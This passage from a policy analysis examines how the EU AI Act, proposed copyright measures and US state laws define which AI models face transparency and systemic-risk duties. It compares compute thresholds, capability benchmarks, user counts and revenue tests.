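The Commission could adopt a volume test by revising its Guidelines, as long as it treated volume as a sign of generality, as recital 98 does. A revised criterion could cover language models that exceed either 10^23 FLOP or a set number of tokens, which would include Model A. The Commission could also rewrite its music example if it decided that composing involves a wide range of tasks.

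The other criteria are unrelated to generality, so the Commission cannot introduce them by interpretation. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act to base the copyright policy and summary duties on protected works, competing output or turnover, or to apply those duties without a threshold. Supervision by the EUIPO or national authorities would also need an amendment, because only the Commission enforces Chapter V.

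The Parliament and the Council could instead put a disclosure duty into copyright law and leave the AI Act as it is. In its resolution, the Parliament leans this way, calling for an additional legal framework on the licensing of works for generative AI. Copyright law already applies to anyone who copies a work, so a duty there could cover the music company and the firm with the 10,000 books without anyone having to settle whether their models are general-purpose. However, the AI Office's existing power to fine model providers would not extend to this duty.

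The levies would raise money but would not show what a company had copied. Calvez's plan would need French legislation, and the German government wants its payment scheme at EU level.

### The Commission's copyright review

In its reply to the Parliament, the Commission did not take up the wider scope. It noted that the duties in points (c) and (d) fall on providers of general-purpose models, and promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need. It also recommends that providers voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, more about their use of works from particular internet domains.

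The Commission is reviewing the 2019 copyright directive. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *Copyright* that the Commission preferred a separate "targeted initiative" to reopening the directive, which had caused a fierce political fight. OPI, the Greek copyright office, says the planned law is titled a directive "enhancing the copyright environment for European creativity and innovation".

A consultation on the options ran until 3 November 2026. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a central register of opt-outs, disclosure by web crawlers, record keeping, independent audits and disclosure orders in court. The Commission says that the list is incomplete and does not indicate its preferences.

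Another option is a presumption, tied to existing transparency obligations, that a company has used protected content. If "existing" refers to Article 53, the presumption would not apply to the maker of a narrow music generator, which has no such obligations to breach. The 10^23 criterion would then help decide who faces the presumption as well as who must publish a summary of its training content.

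Calea Europeană's *Germania și alte zece state membre solicită Comisiei Europene* reports that eleven countries, including Germany, Spain and Poland, used a note for a meeting of culture ministers to ask the Commission for a proposal as soon as possible. UA.News reports that there were fifteen. Germany also wants all providers of AI models on the EU market to confirm that they comply with EU copyright law, wherever they trained the models. Taken literally, that is a copyright duty without a compute threshold. But the German government also warned that new rules could make base models more expensive or harder to get.

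The Commission plans to present a package that includes copyright in the second quarter of 2027. The Parliament and the Council would then have to approve any directive, and each member state would have to write it into national law. The 2019 directive took about two and a half years from proposal to adoption, and member states had two more years to apply it. At that pace, a new duty would apply to developers from about 2031.

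### Presuming that a company used a work

A presumption of use would also help rightsholders, by shifting the burden of proof in court rather than changing who must publish a summary. The Parliament wants the Commission to propose one for any generative model or system on the EU market. If a provider had not fully met the transparency duties in the resolution, the court would presume that it had used protected works unless the provider proved otherwise. If the rightsholder won, the provider would also pay the reasonable legal costs.

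The French Senate unanimously passed a bill with a different trigger on 8 April 2026. Its single article, reproduced in Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, would require courts in civil cases to presume that the provider of a model or system had used a work if any indication from its development, deployment or output made this plausible. The bill contains no threshold for compute, data or turnover, so it would apply to all five models in the table.

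The French version would help a songwriter who can get a model to reproduce part of her lyrics. It would help her less if her songs left no trace in the output, because she would have no indication to show the court. The Parliament's version would help her more in that case, since a provider's silence would be enough to trigger it. But it would work only if the law first imposed the wider transparency duties, whereas the French bill would work without them.

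News Media Europe supports the French approach and reports that an expert group in Denmark has also recommended a presumption. Initiative Urheberrecht wants Germany to follow the French model. Mensch objects that, with a training collection of billions of words, a company could prove it had not used a work only by exposing trade secrets. An opinion article, Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), similarly calls it impossible to prove that a work was not used, and predicts more lawsuits and a disadvantage for French AI companies.

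This objection is strong where a company no longer has its training data, but a company that kept the data can search it for a particular text. A court could also have an expert do the search in confidence. The presumption would therefore give developers of any size a reason to keep records, without an authority having to check each developer. It would also expose small firms to lawsuits they could lose merely because their records were poor. The trade association Afnum adds that a rightsholder could sue developers, distributors and business users alike.

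The bill has stalled in the National Assembly, the lower house. CNews' *IA générative* (2026) reported that a committee approved it by 29 votes to 8 on 2 June, but that the governing coalition was divided. Prisca Thévenot, a member of the president's party, warned that the bill would penalise French companies and wanted a European solution. Deputies from that party later tabled about a hundred amendments, which Sacem, the French music authors' society, called obstruction. The deputies withdrew them, and the committee adopted a compromise. On 19 November, the day the Socialist group had reserved for its own bills, the Assembly ran out of time before it reached the bill.

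## Criteria proposed for capability and risk

The obvious way to find general or dangerous models without counting compute is to test what they can do. Article 51 already allows benchmarks, and a Commission footnote leaves open their use for the lower threshold too. The Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 15 outside experts, whose studies propose tests based on capability, number of users and change in behaviour. The four studies described below leave the legal thresholds to the Commission.

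### Testing for generality

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, turn the definition in Article 3(63) into a set of abilities. They start with 14 abilities inspired by a theory of human intelligence and keep four: attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. In their view, a model that is consistently good at these is general enough to count as a general-purpose AI model.

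The test has four steps:

1. The tester excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks.
2. A language model rates how much each test question demands of each ability, following written rubrics. An existing collection, ADeLe, has more than 16,000 questions rated in this way.
3. The tester runs the model on the questions and finds, for each ability, the level of difficulty at which it gets half of them right. Questions that demand more of some other ability are left out of that calculation.
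4. The tester averages the scores, or counts how many of them reach a minimum.

Because the scale measures difficulty, testers can replace old benchmarks with harder ones and keep the same scale. Researchers also used the ratings to forecast which unseen questions a model would answer correctly. On a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the forecasts routinely scored 0.85 or more.

Burden and colleagues report scores for 15 models, and the table includes seven of them. The thresholds of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 are within the range they tested.

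| Model | Average ability | Passes at 3.5? | Passes at 4.0? | Passes at 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | No | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Qwen, 7 billion, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 3.68 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen, 14 billion, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
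| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Distilled models are the best argument for testing. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scores almost as well as a model with 405 billion because it learned from the answers of a much stronger model. The Commission does not count the stronger model's training compute toward the distilled model's total.

The choice of threshold matters far more than the way of averaging. Of the 15 models, eight pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. Burden and colleagues think 4.0 fits what experts would call general-purpose, and name GPT-4o as a model it would include, but the average they report for GPT-4o is 3.90. The largest Llama would also fail to qualify as general-purpose at 4.0, even though the Act would presume that it had systemic risk, since by the Commission's formula training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Both models would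 pass at 3.5, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model of the kind behind the first ChatGPT, would still fail.

The levels also have no clear meaning in human terms. Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating the scale so that about one person in 1,000 can answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 4. On that calibration, 4.0 would be a much higher standard than "competently" normally implies. Measuring the top of the scale directly would be impractical, because confirming that one person in 100,000 can answer a question means testing about 100,000 people. Researchers would have to extrapolate from easier questions, and the result would depend on whether they recruited scientists or the general public.

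The test might also exclude image generators, which the Commission now covers above 10^23 FLOP. Burden and colleagues would adapt the questions to each model's kind of output, but few image generators could show much logical or quantitative reasoning in pictures. If image generators were excluded, illustrators would lose the training-content summaries they can currently expect. A company can also run the test only once it has a model, and by then it has already collected its training data.

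### Testing for the most advanced models

Identifying systemic-risk models requires ranking them, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, propose six benchmarks for this. MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, and MATH-level-5 has hard mathematical problems. HumanEval has short programming tasks, while SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test whether a model can work as an agent on software and machine-learning projects.

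The method was tested on 33 models with the first four benchmarks. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, gave the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models.

A model's score is the weighted sum of its results on four benchmarks, minus 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference model for their example. It got 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, 73.5% on MMLU-Pro, 47.6% on MATH-level-5 and 90.2% on HumanEval, which gives a weighted score of about 0.98, or 0.99 before rounding the weights. Any model that scored at least as well would have high-impact capabilities. Nine of the 33 models reached that score, including GPT-4o.

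This test and the compute threshold can conflict in both directions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 1.11 and passed, while the largest Llama scored 0.52 and failed. If both had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, training would have taken 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen, below the current threshold, and 3.6 × 10^25 for Llama, above it.

The ranking barely changed when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one of the four benchmarks. This is good evidence that the benchmarks measure something in common, but not that they measure danger. The researchers prefer benchmarks of general ability, and they note that a coding test is little use for judging biological abilities. A model that excelled only at designing toxins could rank low.

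Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5, so those benchmarks can hardly distinguish the leading models of late 2026. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months. They chose GPT-4o as the example reference model for February 2025, but by July they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. A company planning a long training run could not be sure which benchmarks or reference model would apply when the run finished.

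Small errors in running the tests can have large effects. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of its time, ranked third from last among the 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe this as a known fault in a proof of concept. They want the regulator to publish exact instructions and ideally the software.

A company could also cheat by training on the test questions to look better or by holding its model back to stay out of the class. Hobbhahn and colleagues rely partly on reputation to prevent this, since a poor score puts off customers. That should work for a company that sells its model as the best available, but less well for one that sells a cheap model for routine work. They would also ban training on the questions, use hidden questions, and let the regulator's result replace the company's if it was substantially higher.

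Burden and colleagues reject simple averages across benchmarks because a 10-point gain means different things on an easy test and a hard one. This objection is serious if the law needs an absolute standard such as competence, but it matters less for ranking models that all take the same tests.

### An optional capability test

In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft asked the Commission to keep using compute for now, raise the upper threshold to 10^26 FLOP and add a capability-based approach as an "optional alternative" for companies. It accepted that the law could not yet rely fully on capability tests, because benchmarks saturate, change quickly and lack common standards.

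Microsoft explains how this would work mainly for modified models. A company that modified a model with systemic risk would run the same benchmarks before and after the change. The draft Code of Practice accepted a modified model as "safely derived" only if, among other conditions, it scored no higher than the original on all leading benchmarks of general ability. Microsoft thought it should be enough for the model to score no higher in a majority of the relevant categories, and listed six: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long documents, autonomy and tool use, and software engineering.

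A majority rule would be risky. A modified model could become much better at acting autonomously and writing software, the two skills that matter most for cyberattacks, and still count as no more capable than the original if it got slightly worse in the other four categories.

Making the test optional creates another problem, because a company would choose it only if it expected a more favourable result than the compute threshold gives. The test would exempt some models above the threshold but would never cover a highly capable model below it. The Commission did not adopt the test as a separate route, although companies can still cite benchmark results when they dispute a classification.

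### Compute used to answer questions

Reasoning models gain some of their ability from inference compute, so Caputo suggests that regulators monitor it, along with data and advances in algorithms. A legal threshold for inference compute would be hard to write, because the same model may use a thousand times more compute on a mathematical proof than on a greeting, and the user often decides how much.

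A regulator could measure the capacity of data centres instead. The US executive order that President Trump revoked set a threshold for data centres at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, alongside its threshold for models. A data centre of that size running at full speed would perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. Capacity is known before any model comes out, and it covers the computation used for both training and answering. But a large data centre often belongs to a cloud company with thousands of customers, so the threshold would identify the data centre and its owner but not which model is dangerous.

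Inference compute is probably more useful as a condition of a capability test. The tester would set how many tokens a model may use on each question, preferably the most that its provider offers to customers. DeepSeek-R1 got a poor result because its allowance was too small. Models that anyone can download have no such maximum, so a user willing to wait longer may get better results than the tester did.

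### Number of users

Röttger and colleagues also propose a way to measure a model's reach, which they define as the number of people who give the model an input and get a response. Reading an article that a chatbot wrote does not count, since otherwise every major model would reach almost every internet user.

Each month, every company that gives people access to a model would count the users who made more than a set number of requests that month. It would count registered users by account and unregistered ones by internet address. Companies that sell access through a programming interface (API) would count their customers. The Commission would then add up the reported counts for each model.

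A developer with 3 million chatbot users and 2,000 API customers would report 3,002,000 users. If one of those customers runs an app with 500,000 users, that customer would report 500,000, bringing the total to 3,502,000. This total includes the app company as a customer and may count some people twice because they use both services, but Röttger and colleagues expect such double counting to be negligible.

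The proposal needs two thresholds. Companies above the first would have to report their user numbers. Röttger and colleagues expect it to be in the thousands of users, which would mean reports from hundreds of companies. The second is the point at which a model's reach matters, probably millions of users. Nobody has the EU figures needed to set either threshold, so Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months first. They rule out surveys, because people seldom know which model version they are using, and download counts, which show popularity but not use.

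The EU's Digital Services Act already works in a similar way. It imposes systemic-risk duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Hacker and colleagues think it identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Users are easier to count for a platform, which has one operator and lasts for years, than for a model, which may run on dozens of services and be replaced within months.

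User numbers are known only after release, so they cannot trigger duties during training. Röttger and colleagues also do not count people who run a downloaded model privately. They are mainly concerned with bias in widely used chatbots, which they consider less severe than the worst risks from advanced models but almost certainly a problem already. A count of users would not identify a model that a single person could misuse to build a weapon.

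### Change in behaviour after modification

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a model's behaviour before and after modification to decide whether it has become a new model. The Commission instead chose a criterion based on the compute used for the modification, as a share of the original training compute.

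Their preferred method uses the same four abilities as the test for generality. The tester scores both versions of a model and adds up the differences to get the distance between them. If a model starts at 3.5 on all four, and further training raises its reasoning to 4.1 and its abstraction to 3.9, the distance is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. A company could not shrink the distance by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, because the smaller distances would add up to the same total. But the method ignores the direction of change, so a compressed model that had lost a total of 1.0 in ability would count as equally new.

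The other method compares individual answers. Both versions take the same multiple-choice tests, and a measure called CAPA calculates how far they agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each version assigns the correct answer a probability of 80% on average, and each question has four options. Two such models that were unrelated would agree about 65% of the time. If the observed agreement is 83%, CAPA is about 0.51, about halfway between unrelated models (0) and identical ones (1).

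CAPA can detect a narrow change if the questions cover the right subject, but the result depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because the Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. The scores' breadth is a weakness when assessing dangerous models, because further training that taught a model only how to make a pathogen more contagious would hardly affect the four scores.

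Testing two models for every modification is also a lot of work. Pacchiardi and colleagues would like a simpler substitute, such as cost, compute or amount of data, but found no evidence that any of these predicts how much a model's behaviour changes. They outline experiments to find out, in which researchers would apply a common technique, such as storing a model's weights at 8, 6 or 4 bits each, to several models and measure the distances.

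The Commission could test its one-third rule this way. There is already some reason to doubt the rule for single skills, because a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's results on mathematical word problems.

### Rules that attach to the company

Two US states combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official statute page, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

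| Law | Compute test | Test of the company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
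| New York RAISE Act, first version | Also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Replaced before taking effect |

Under both state laws, whether a developer is covered depends on compute, and the extent of its duties depends on revenue. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the 10^26 figure includes compute used for later fine-tuning. In New York, every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models have no duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Only developers above the revenue line must also publish safety protocols. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies and covers a developer as soon as it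 begins a training run meant to reach the threshold, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary from an insurance publisher.

New York's first version was closer to a test of research spending, because it counted what a company had spent on compute for frontier models. According to the legal news site JD Supra, it exempted accredited universities doing academic research. At the estimate of 7 million dollars for 10^25 FLOP, 100 million dollars would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the 5 million dollars set for distilled models would buy about 7 × 10^24. New York would therefore have covered some distilled models that fall below the EU threshold. The amendment replaced both spending tests with California's revenue figure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty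 for a first violation from 10 million dollars to 1 million.

A company test has advantages for duties that concern a whole organisation, such as protecting model weights from theft. Nobody has to decide whether a release counts as a new model, and the figures come from ordinary accounts. A small firm that trains one large model does not face the same paperwork as a large technology company.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. A laboratory with 2 billion dollars from investors and 50 million in sales could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and escape the heaviest duties. A spending threshold would cover that laboratory, but accountants can disagree about what counts as research, and the threshold would go out of date as chips became cheaper. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind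 the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

These laws use revenue or spending tests in addition to a compute threshold. A retailer with 50 billion dollars in sales is not covered unless it trains a frontier model. Adding a company test narrows what a law covers. It can exempt small developers, but it cannot extend the law to a dangerous model below the compute threshold, such as one trained with 10^25 FLOP.

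### Compute first, then a capability test

A regulator can use compute to select the models worth testing, then use capability tests to decide which of them belong in the class. Capability tests are slower but closer to what the law is about.

The AI Act already comes close to a two-step design with its 10^25 FLOP threshold, but benchmarks are used only if the company disputes the presumption, and the Commission has not specified which ones count. Under a full two-step design, every model above the compute threshold would take the same tests.

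Hobbhahn and colleagues designed their benchmarks to run in stages, so that weak models drop out before the expensive tests. Their cut-off scores are only illustrative, but applying them to their 33 models gives an idea of the savings. As a rule of thumb, they consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than 1,000 dollars or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run. The table uses three days for every benchmark, so its time estimates are upper limits.

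| Stage | A model drops out if it scores | Models tested | Models left | Staff time at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Below 65% | 33 | 14 | 99 days |
| GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 | Below 40% or below 45% respectively | 14 | 11 | 84 days |
| HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench | Below the reference model overall | 11 | 9 | 99 days |

The total is 282 days, compared with 594 if every model took all six tests. The last stage shows the result on the four benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues ran. The mistake with DeepSeek-R1 would have eliminated the model at the first stage, where it scored 49.9%. A staged test therefore needs a way to reinstate a model that clearly should not have been rejected.

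The 36-person evaluation unit that Stan reported has about 7,900 working days a year. Running all six benchmarks would take the unit up to 360 days for 20 models, less than 5% of its time, and up to 3,600 days for 200 models, nearly half. If providers ran the tests on 200 models and the unit repeated one in ten, it would need up to 360 days, plus time to read the other results. The unit would also have to choose new benchmarks and a new reference model every six months, however few models it tested.

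The ability-based test for generality takes a lot of work at the start, when experts have to write the rubrics and calibrate the scale against people. After that, a language model can rate new questions automatically. Running the test on every model above 10^23 FLOP would still be a large task for providers, many of them small companies. It might make more sense to reserve it for doubtful cases, such as a model just below the threshold or a specialised model well above it.

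The compute threshold would still determine which models get a capability test, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would exclude a distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Because the capability test would remove the weaker models, the Commission could set the compute threshold lower than if compute were the only criterion. Erben and colleagues' advice to raise it to 10^26 makes most sense without such a test. Lowering it to 10^24 would catch more of the efficient models, but each one would add as much as 18 days of testing, and developers that never expected to fall under the systemic-risk rules would have to notify the Commission.
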